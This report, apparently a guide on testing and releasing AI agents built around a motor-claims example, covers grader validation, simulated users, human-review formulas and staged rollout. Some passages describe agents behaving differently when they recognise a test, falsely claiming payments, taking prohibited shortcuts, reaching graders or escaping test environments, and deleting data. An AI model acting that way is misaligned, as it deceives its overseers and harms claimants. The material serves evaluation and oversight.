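A test environment should therefore not contain any working passwords or tokens for live systems. Its network should block all outside connections except those the test needs, and staff should try to break out of the environment themselves before they run an agent in it. Telling the agent to stay inside is not enough. The agent should not be able to reach the success criteria or the grader, and the Hugging Face attack makes this concern more pressing. Someone also needs to watch the runs and be able to stop them.

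### Graders and how to validate them

Fixed checks are programs that compare a run with a rule, such as whether the payment was £320 or whether the policy lookup came first. They cost little to run and give the same answer every time, but they only work if someone can state the rule exactly. Experts can judge whether a letter would mislead a claimant, but they are slow and some mark more severely than others. Language models can read thousands of letters and apply written guidance to them, but they also make mistakes.

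*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model graders, argues that a model that only reads what it is given is suited to judging open-ended replies but less suited to judging an agent's work, where claims need checking against outside records. For example, if the motor-claims agent writes "I have paid you £380" without making the payment, a grader that sees only the conversation may mark the claim as true. The survey favours graders that gather evidence themselves. A fixed check is simpler when it can verify the claim, as it can with a payment record.

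To find out whether a model grader is accurate, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 95% of runs are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a run. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

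*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate mobile phones, and *ClawTrack* (2026) scores individual turns in an agent's work. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) checks whether agents reach intermediate goals, and *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) looks for errors in work that several agents do together.

| Source | What people checked | Kappa between grader and people | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
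| *iPrefBench* | 100 trajectories | 0.94 on task success | Only one person checked each trajectory |
| *ClawTrack* | 50 turns on four dimensions | 0.85 | Small sample |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | 73 intermediate goals from 20 samples | 0.84–0.92 | Ambiguous cases counted as agreement |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four kinds of error | 0.51–0.73 | Experts often disagreed with each other |

It is important to compare the grader's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. In *ClawTrack*, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.87, so the grader did about as well as another expert would have. In *The Collaboration Tax*, it was only 0.40 when the experts looked for invented facts in long transcripts, while the grader's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.71. The paper attributes this gap to the majority vote evening out differences in how strict each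 expert is. That is plausible, but such low agreement could also mean that the experts were using different definitions of an invented fact.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a good procedure for validating a grader. Three experts independently labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the grader's verdicts. They received the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the grader, so any disagreement would come from judgement rather than missing information.

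If the agent fails on 2% of claims, a random sample of 100 trajectories will contain only about two failures, which is too few to show how often the grader misses one. The insurer should also give the grader trajectories with known errors, such as a payment to the wrong person or a skipped policy check. If the grader catches all 60 errors in a test like this, the insurer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of errors of those kinds.

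The miss rate affects the result of the whole test. If a grader overlooks a share *m* of failures and reports none in *n* claims, the rule of three becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

With 3,000 clean claims, a grader that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Why passing a test may not be enough

The argument "it passed, so it will work in use" has four premises:

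1. The test cases resemble live work.
2. Simulated users behave like real people.
3. The agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.
4. The grader is right.

If all four hold, and the sample is large enough, the failure rate in the test is a good estimate of the failure rate in use. If one is false, the test can still find faults, but its failure rate may be far from the rate customers experience.

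Test cases from public benchmarks resemble live work the least. A model may have seen the tasks in its training data, which could give it an advantage that it won't have on new work. Seshadri and colleagues used the older model GPT-4o partly because it was released before τ-bench. The insurer can largely avoid this problem by testing on its own unpublished claims.

The claims in a test set may become less typical of those the agent will handle. A sample from the summer contains few accidents on ice, and claimants may describe accidents differently once they know that an agent will read the account. Testing on recent held-out claims reduces these differences. Shadow running, in which the agent works on live claims but its output is not used, can reveal some of the remaining differences.

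### Simulated users are too easy to work with

The best direct comparison of simulated and human users comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier when they played the customer, with the agent's success rate reaching as high as 77.8%.

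The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more polite than the human participants and gave more information at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People also used more accusatory language when they were dissatisfied. The participants were paid volunteers playing a role, so a real customer with a damaged car may be even less patient.

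The choice of simulated user also affects the score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks with seven simulated users. Its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulated user. The agent attempted each task only once with each simulated user, so chance may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

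In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful run because it had less to find out. In the insurer's test, if the simulated claimant sent the missing estimate without being asked, the agent would pass without showing that it can notice a missing document.

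An average can hide these differences. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated users ran evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the average 50%. The average with participants in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the two rates differed by an average of about 15 percentage points across difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Part of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. If the agent failed a task five times through bad luck, the task will tend to look easier when someone tries it again.

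The same researchers found that the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Chance in the sorting doesn't explain the difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. An insurer that tests only with simulated users writing in a standard style could release an agent that serves some customers much worse than others, and the test results wouldn't show it.

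When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to act more like people on 50 tasks, some features of the conversations became more human, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They still defend simulated users as a fast and repeatable way to compare agents, and recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. That seems right for the insurer too. If two versions of its agent face the same simulated claimants, much of the bias may cancel out, but estimating how often the agent will fail with real claimants requires real people. Volunteers alone may not be enough, since Forrester warns that they can be more enthusiastic than the average user.

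### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale as the discrimination score, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

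This result is also evidence against the premise that test cases resemble live work, because the models must have picked up on some difference. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the result may overstate how often models notice tests on their own. The researchers describe it as an upper bound, assuming the models answered honestly. The transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may not match what a given company's agents handle.

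Recognising a test matters only if the agent then acts differently. It might follow the rules more carefully because it expects somebody to check, in which case the test would overstate how well it behaves in real use. It might also be less careful because it assumes a simulated payment can't hurt anyone, and then the test would understate it.

The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarises work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they are being tested and that this inflates their measured safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was under evaluation. That decision was a precaution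 and does not show that the model behaved differently.

However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Lost in Simulation*, who found that only five of 25 models had a gap above 1% in how readily they complied with requests in the two kinds of setting. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without remarking on it.

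This problem probably affects some tests of the motor-claims agent more than others. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, so the agent seems less likely to change how it calculates a windscreen payment than how it responds to a hidden instruction. The agent's instructions may also matter. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that commented most on being tested had instructions that made it wary of exploitation. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers ran each question once, in one long conversation per character. If the pattern holds, telling a claims agent to look out for fraud could make it more suspicious of tests, which is another reason to test the configured system.

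The insurer can remove obvious clues, such as claim numbers beginning with "TEST" or twenty accidents on the same street. It can also search the trajectories for remarks about being tested and check whether those runs have different results. Neither step will catch an agent that notices a test but doesn't mention it. To catch one, the insurer needs to compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on live claims.

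### When the grader is wrong

Changing the grader can change a result even when the agent's answers stay the same. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) replaced one model grader with another, and the measured rate of unsafe compliance rose from 6.4% to 17.4%. The two graders agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.9% of cases, but their kappa on whether it had complied unsafely was only 0.47. A deployer should therefore ask graders questions that are as concrete as possible, such as whether the agent paid before it checked the policy, rather than whether it behaved responsibly.

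A grader's errors can also fall unevenly across the models being tested, which its average accuracy would not reveal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a small model as a grader to label refusals, then checked the labels with a screening method validated against human judgment. The screen flagged 36.5% of 218,901 refusal labels as probably wrong. Correcting them made little difference for most of the 26 models, but for one model the effect under study almost disappeared, falling from 20.5% to 1.9%, because the grader had mislabeled that model's long, evasive answers as refusals.

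Fixed checks can expose a model grader's mistakes. Jain and Sandhu used a model to grade their simulated users, then used software to look for cases where the user had failed to take a required action. They found 54. In 20 of them, the model grader had considered a criterion directly related to the missing action and still passed the user.

Fixed checks may test the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants saw failure or only partial success in 33% of the runs that τ-bench passed, and success in 70.6% of the runs that it failed. Customers can also be wrong, since they may be happy with a refund that the airline's rules forbid. But with this much disagreement, the insurer should read a sample of both passed and failed runs before it trusts either verdict.

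### The August 2026 checklist

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, by Huo and colleagues, includes a checklist of ten questions for organisations. Five concern the period before release: whether the organisation records trajectories, has identified the failures most likely in its own field, has set acceptance criteria, has tested the complete process in a realistic environment, and has arranged human oversight and a way to reverse changes. The other five cover monitoring and improvement after release.

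The checklist's main strength is that it covers the agent's actions as well as its final output. Organisations following it also base acceptance criteria on many runs or on the steps taken, not on the output of a single run. An insurer that followed this advice would catch the £380 payment made before the policy check. The advice to start with likely failures in one's own field is also sensible, because a benchmark for coding agents will not include contradictory insurance clauses.

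However, a company could easily answer these questions after running only a weak test. An insurer could run 20 windscreen claims with an unusually helpful simulated claimant, have an unvalidated model grade them, and truthfully report that it had set criteria and tested the whole process. The questions don't cover whether anyone has checked the grader or the simulated users against people, whether the developers had already seen the test cases, or what failure rate the test could rule out.

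The checklist also recommends an environment "as close to production as possible" but doesn't cover whether it is isolated. Working connections to outside services make a test environment more realistic and harder for the agent to recognise as a test, but they also let the agent do real harm. The incidents of 2026 suggest that deployers should put isolation first, then make the test as realistic as they can with real claims and accurate copies of the tools.

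The question of whether testing has been adequate comes last, in the phase for agents already in sustained use, but a deployer needs an answer before release. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for adequate testing, and that developers rely on their own judgement about which unusual cases to include and how many failures to accept. Until a standard exists, the insurer can at least list the most serious errors its agent could make, record how many varied cases tested for each one, and state the failure rate that those cases rule out.

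## Deciding whether to release an agent, and with how much human review

A failure rate from testing measures how often the agent fails when it works alone. Once the insurer releases the agent, human reviewers will decide some claims, and claimants care whether the final decision is right. The insurer therefore has to judge the agent and its reviewers together.

### The agent and its reviewers as one system

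Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for making this decision. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. They call the method READY, for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. In its simplest form, the agent finishes a case, and a fixed rule then either accepts the result or sends the case to a person. The reliability of the whole system is

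$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Here *c* is the share of cases that the rule accepts without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *h* is the success rate among the cases that people review. The *review rate*, the share of cases that a person checks before the result takes effect, is 1 − *c*.

Suppose the insurer is comparing two agents, A and B. Each gets 80% of claims right, and the insurer's reviewers get 95% right. Both agents state how confident they are in each decision. Agent A's confidence is informative. The 60% of claims it is surest of are 92% right, and the rest are only 62% right. If the insurer accepts the confident 60% and reviews the other 40%, then

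$$R = 0.6 \times 0.92 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.932$$

Agent B's confidence is uninformative, so it gets 80% right on whichever claims the insurer accepts. At the same 40% review rate, the system with agent B reaches only 86%. To match 93.2%, the insurer has to review 88% of claims:

$$R = 0.12 \times 0.80 + 0.88 \times 0.95 = 0.932$$

At 10,000 claims a month, agent A needs 4,000 reviews and agent B needs 8,800. If each review costs £10, agent B costs £48,000 a month more to run, although the two agents would score the same on an accuracy test.

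Poor calibration does not prevent this. An agent that reports 99% confidence on easy claims and 97% on hard ones is badly overconfident, but the insurer can still separate the two with a threshold of 98%. The rule can also use other signals, such as the size of the claim or whether two runs gave the same result.

If reviewers get 95% of claims right, reviewing every claim gives 95% accuracy. A rule for choosing which claims to review can do better only if the agent is more accurate than the reviewers on some claims. The formula implies that reviewing those claims makes the result worse.

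Treating *h* as a constant is also risky, because a good rule sends people the claims that are hard for the agent, and many of those are hard for people too. If reviewers are right on only 85% of the claims that agent A is unsure about, *R* falls from 93.2% to 89.2%. The insurer should measure *h* on the claims that its rule would send for review, and should show reviewers the agent's answer during the test, since they may trust it too much.

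### Choosing a rule and confirming it

The insurer now needs a confidence threshold. READY's procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent on a development set of cases and record its confidence and whether it succeeded.
2. Try different thresholds on those results, and choose the cheapest one that meets the reliability target.
3. Freeze the rule.
4. Apply it to held-out cases, and approve the system only if a lower confidence bound on *R* reaches the target.

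The insurer needs only one set of runs to compare all the thresholds, because the rule applies only after the agent has finished. But the threshold that did best on the development set probably did so partly by luck, and will tend to do worse on new claims. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed five percentage points above the target when they chose each rule. Over a range of targets, 95% of their rules passed on held-out cases, compared with 46% of those chosen without a margin. If a rule fails, the insurer needs new held-out claims to test another.

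The lower bound matters because a good result on a few hundred claims may also be partly luck. Suppose the whole system, with reviewers handling their share, gets 466 of 500 held-out claims right, or 93.2%. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 91%, so the test supports a target of 90% but not 93%. At the same observed rate, supporting a 92% target would take about 1,400 claims, and a 93% target about 44,000. The insurer should therefore choose a target before the test and check that it has enough claims to confirm that target.

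Often nobody has reviewed the test cases, and the deployer has to assume a value for *h*. The approval is then conditional on that assumption. READY makes the condition explicit by calculating the weakest reviewer performance at which the system would still qualify. Suppose agent A's rule accepts 300 of the 500 held-out claims, and 276 of those are right. The lower bound on *a* is about 89%. With a target of 90%, the weakest acceptable *h* is

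$$h_{\min} = \frac{0.90 - 0.6 \times 0.889}{0.4} \approx 0.92$$

The insurer can then have experts recheck a sample of reviewed claims. If the reviewers got fewer than 92% right, the approval no longer holds.

*R* counts every failure equally, so READY includes an optional limit on severe losses. One version caps the probability of a named event, such as a wrongful refusal. Another limits *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

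In a test of 500 claims, the worst 1% is five claims. If two of them are wrongful refusals of £3,000 and three are £40 overpayments, the average loss is £1,224. If one of the overpayments were another £3,000 refusal, the average would be £1,816. An estimate that changes this much with a single claim is a poor basis for release. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence in such cases instead of relaxing the limit. The insurer would find it more practical to cap the probability of a named event, because it already tests rare, costly claims separately.

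### Sixteen systems and 750 patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on the retrospective review of hospital records. They used cases that much the same team had already built for *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). To build them, the team wrote 25 questions with clinicians and applied each to 30 real patients' records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the scan time and the relevant blood tests, apply a published standard, and answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence.

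The researchers ran 16 systems on all 750 cases, used 375 of them (the development cases) to choose the rules, and held out the other 375. They set a reliability target of 76% and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. The table shows nine of the systems. Accuracy and discrimination come from the development cases, and the other figures come from the held-out cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Discrimination | Review rate | Lower bound on *R* | Weakest acceptable *h* |
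|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 72.5% | Fails at any value |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
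| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |

The other seven systems all qualified, with review rates between 32.5% and 67.7%.

Chatrath and colleagues emphasise the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The two differ in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people need to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. These figures probably understate the difference, because Sonnet 5 also reached higher reliability. For both systems to reach an estimated 85% reliability on the held-out cases, people would have to review 59.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

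Accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems (−0.12), so a deployer can't assume that the most accurate agent is also the best at indicating which cases need review.

The results for GLM-5.2 show why a lower bound is necessary. Its rule sent 10.9% of cases to people, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. But the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target, and even perfect reviewers would have raised that bound by only about one point because they would see so few cases. With a larger safety margin, people would have had to review 32.0% of GLM-5.2's cases, more than for Opus 5 or GPT-5.5, which have the same accuracy.

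A rule also needs enough different confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and no threshold between them met the target on the development cases. It qualified only because people reviewed every case, so only fourteen of the fifteen qualifying systems decided any cases alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the best discrimination but needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax M3, which was equally accurate. The nearest available threshold gave Qwen an estimated reliability of 87.4%, well above the target. Because the review rate at a single target can be misleading, a deployer should compare agents at several targets.

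### How much the clinical study supports

A target of 76% would be far too low for most high-stakes work. At the motor insurer, it would permit 2,400 wrong results a month. Once the target reached 85% in the study, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. The difference between agents also depends on the target. At 71%, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same review rate, about 12%, although GPT-5.4 narrowly failed to qualify. At 80%, the rates were 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 59.2% for GPT-5.4, so an insurer that needs 95% reliability can't use these figures to choose an agent.

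The researchers also assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which the benchmark's evidence suggests is optimistic. Two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them. At least one was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 10%. An *h* of 90% is therefore the highest value consistent with these results, although 25 cases is a small sample. With *h* at 80%, the average review rate across all targets rises from 53.0% to 76.3%.

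Some conclusions depend less on this assumption than others. Sonnet 5 would still qualify at the 76% target if reviewers got only 67.7% of their cases right. GPT-5.6 Luna would qualify only if reviewers got at least 89.0% right, so even slightly weaker reviewers could disqualify it.

The reference answers are uncertain too. Three AI systems, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each case with access to the full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also tested, so the scoring could favour them if they repeated the mistakes they made as judges. Clinicians agreed with the reference answer in 64 of 70 sampled cases, but they worked from the three systems' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they might have missed evidence that all three systems overlooked.

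*R* is an average, so it also depends on the mix of cases. Chatrath and colleagues call the mix natural in the READY paper, but in the benchmark paper they say they deliberately balanced it to include more difficult and inconclusive cases. A hospital with more straightforward records might need less review. All the records came from one medical centre.

A stricter definition of success changes the results considerably. In 21.9% of runs, the agent took a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and the rate for two Gemini Flash systems rose from about 38% to 100% at the 76% target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 narrowed, with GPT-5.4 at 46.9% and Sonnet 5 at 41.6%. The paper's text describes both as undeployable under the stricter definition, but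 its table shows that both qualified.

A simpler rule did about as well as using the confidence threshold alone. It sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person and applied the threshold only to the rest. The rule needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% against 53.0%, because inconclusive verdicts were wrong much more often. Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste reviewers' time. An insurer should likewise try obvious rules, such as reviewing every claim with an injury, before it relies on an agent's stated confidence.

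Scale AI has a commercial interest in these findings. In the company's announcement, *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu present READY as a growing suite of industry benchmarks, with financial services to follow, and argue that ordinary capability scores are not enough. That gives them a reason to emphasise pairs of systems with equal accuracy and different review rates. However, they also published the result for the simpler rule, which does not help their case, and the formula is easy to check. The method seems sound, but the review rates come from one kind of work and an assumed *h*, so a deployer should not reuse them.

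The clinical agents also had an unusually simple job. Their runs ended once they had written a report, so the researchers could try any review rule on the saved runs. A claims agent writes to customers and makes payments as it works. If a handler rejects a payment halfway through, the rest of the run changes, and a saved run can't show how. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing rules that let a reviewer intervene during a run requires new runs or a simulation, and they leave large-scale tests to future work.

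### Shadow running

Saved runs aren't enough to decide this, so a deployer can release the agent in stages and give it more authority as evidence accumulates. The first stage is shadow running. For a month, the motor insurer could run its agent on every new claim while human handlers made all the decisions. The agent's tools would need read-only access to live records.

Shadow running can reveal problems that don't appear in a test environment, such as missing records, slow tools and kinds of claim that the test set left out. *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends it for this reason. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that chooses how to process each task, proposes using shadow running to estimate costs and how often the new system disagrees with the old one. The insurer can also measure what share of current claims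 its rule would send for review, and check whether the agent behaves differently on live claims than it did in the test.

When the agent and a handler disagree, either may be wrong. If they differ on 1,500 of 10,000 claims, a senior handler should decide a sample of those claims without knowing which answer came from the agent. The sample should also include some claims on which they agree, because both may have misread the same clause.

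Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the agent's messages, because they never receive them. Suppose a claimant reports a dented door and the handler asks for photographs, while the agent would have asked for a repair estimate. When the claimant sends the photographs, the insurer can see how the agent handles them, but not whether the claimant would have understood the agent's request, ignored it, complained about it or abandoned the claim. Shadow running can test less of an exchange with a customer the longer that exchange is.

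### A small share of cases

The insurer can learn how customers react only by letting the agent deal with some of them. Engineers call a release to a small share of cases a *canary*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to training systems by trial and error, places this step after shadow running in safety-critical work, because the new system's actions have real effects during a canary release.

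Sources differ on how widely to release a new version at first. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes releasing new versions to 1–5% of customers while staff monitor satisfaction, errors and escalations. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which covers AI systems that companies use internally, gives 10% as an example. It notes that a change can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual documents that appear only in live use.

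The number of cases in a trial release matters more than the percentage of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of changes to a model's instructions, suggests releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24–48 hours. That may be enough for a busy website, but 5% of the insurer's claims is about 17 a day. After two days without an error, the insurer could only be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 9%. After a month and 500 claims without an error, that limit would be 0.6%, provided someone checked every claim. Some errors also take weeks to surface, because a claimant may not learn that a payment was too small until the garage sends its bill.

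*MetaRoute-Bench* recommends starting with low-risk tasks, which limits the harm but also what the insurer can learn. Good results from a month of windscreen claims are little evidence of how the agent will handle disputed collisions. To compare the agent with human handlers fairly, the insurer should assign eligible claims between them at random. Otherwise the agent might look better because it received easier claims. If splitting claims within an office is impractical, the insurer can use a *stepped-wedge* design, in which offices switch to the agent one after another in random order.

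### Limits on authority

Testing estimates how often an agent will fail, and limits on its authority reduce the damage from each failure. For example, a cap of £100 per payment prevents a single £3,000 overpayment, but the agent could still make hundreds of wrong payments. Adding a daily cap of £2,000 across all its payments means that a fault nobody notices for three days can cost at most £6,000. The payment service must enforce both caps, because the agent might not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions.

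A spending limit protects the insurer better than it protects claimants, because an agent can wrongly propose refusing claims, or keep asking for unnecessary documents, without spending anything. Those actions need their own limits, such as a rule that a claim goes to a person after the agent's second request for documents.

The insurer can require a person's approval before the agent takes an action that is hard to undo. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends matching the controls to what the agent can do. A small live release may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while one that can change records may need shadow running or approval for each action. Requiring approval also produces evidence, because the insurer can record how often handlers reject proposed payments and why. This record is useful only if handlers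 examine the proposals before deciding.

Sometimes a delay can replace an approval. If the payment service holds every payment for 24 hours, the insurer can cancel a wrong one without checking each in advance. The claimant waits a day longer, and a person or an automated check must still catch the error before the payment goes out.

These limits should apply to each configured system separately. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many of an organisation's agents may share an underlying model, so one weakness can affect all of them at once. A model's success in paying small claims is therefore a poor reason to let it change customers' policies.

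### Stopping and going back

*Rollback* means returning to the previous system, which for the insurer may be human handlers. The insurer should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who has authority to order it. Otherwise, staff may spend days debating whether a run of errors is bad luck.

The trigger for stopping a release has to balance false alarms against missed faults. Suppose staff check the agent's claims in batches of 100 and stop the release if a batch contains five or more errors. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, about 5% of batches would trigger a stop. If it is 8%, about 91% would. A single serious error, such as a payment to the wrong person, should stop the release.

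Rollback restores the software but does not reverse what the agent has already done. Money sent to the wrong people remains in their accounts, and claimants still believe what the agent told them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording which version ran, when it ran, how many cases it handled, why it stopped, and any steps to repair its effects. With that record, the insurer can find every affected claimant. The insurer also needs a plan for claims still in progress, because a handler who takes over halfway through needs to know what the agent has already promised.

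The insurer should rehearse a rollback before the agent handles any real claims. It may discover that the handlers who used to do the work have moved to other jobs, or that nobody on duty at the weekend can withdraw the agent's access.

A release plan for the motor-claims agent might look like this:

| Stage | Claims | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 10,000 in one month | Nothing that takes effect | Lower bound on *R* above the target in a sample of 500 |
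| Approval | 500 in one month | Draft letters and payments for a handler to approve | No draft payment to the wrong person |
| Limited release | 500 a month for three months | Pay up to £100 a claim and £2,000 a day | Fewer than five errors in every batch of 100 |
| Wider release | 5,000 a month | Pay up to £500 a claim, with a higher daily cap | Continued checks on a random sample |

An insurer that changes the agent's model or instructions partway through has to decide which stages to repeat, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

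### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that releases an agent in stages. The agent, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the agent to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The agent is not allowed to handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment plan.

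According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that the company would later check a random 10%. Fortune and Medical Economics (2026) report that the initial review covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, not 250 patients in total. The difference matters because a total of 250 patients could include very few people on the less common drugs.

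The results for the first five months came out in May, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician. If we treat the physicians' decisions as correct, the READY formula gives the reliability the system would have had without any further review:

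$$R = 0.72 \times 0.91 + 0.28 \times 1 \approx 0.935$$

About 6.5% of all requests would then have ended in a renewal that a physician would not have approved. If the same rates continued in the second phase, about 65 of the next 1,000 patients would receive such a renewal, and some might take the drug before anyone reviewed the decision.

Before these results, Doctronic had claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. That figure and the later 91% may not measure the same thing, but the gap is a good reason to begin with approval instead of relying on a company's own tests. The 91% is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has started an independent review. If the results covered 250 requests, the lower bound on the 91% would be about 87%.

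Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, because a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but it doesn't justify starting the second. Completing 250 patients shows only that the first phase has reached its planned size. The state also needs to decide what rate of agreement is high enough. It should find out why physicians rejected 9% of the recommendations, since a missed drug interaction is much more serious than a physician's preference for seeing the patient first.

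## When human review is a real check

Utah's pilot begins with review of prescription renewals before they take effect and later moves to review afterwards. Both count as human review, but only review beforehand can keep a wrong prescription from reaching the patient.

### Approval, live supervision and later review

With *approval*, an action takes effect only after a person agrees to it. A claims handler who approves every payment can stop a wrong one before any money leaves the insurer. But she can reject only what the agent proposes, so she can't stop an error such as the agent leaving an injury out of its summary of a claim.

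With *live supervision*, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. This helps with faults that build up over time. A supervisor who sees the agent pay the same garage ten times in an hour can prevent the eleventh payment. Supervision is little use against a fast and destructive action such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

*Review afterwards* can lead to an error being corrected, though it comes too late to prevent it. If the agent underpaid a claimant in March, the insurer can send the difference in April. A reviewer who looks at hundreds of finished claims together may also notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single claim.

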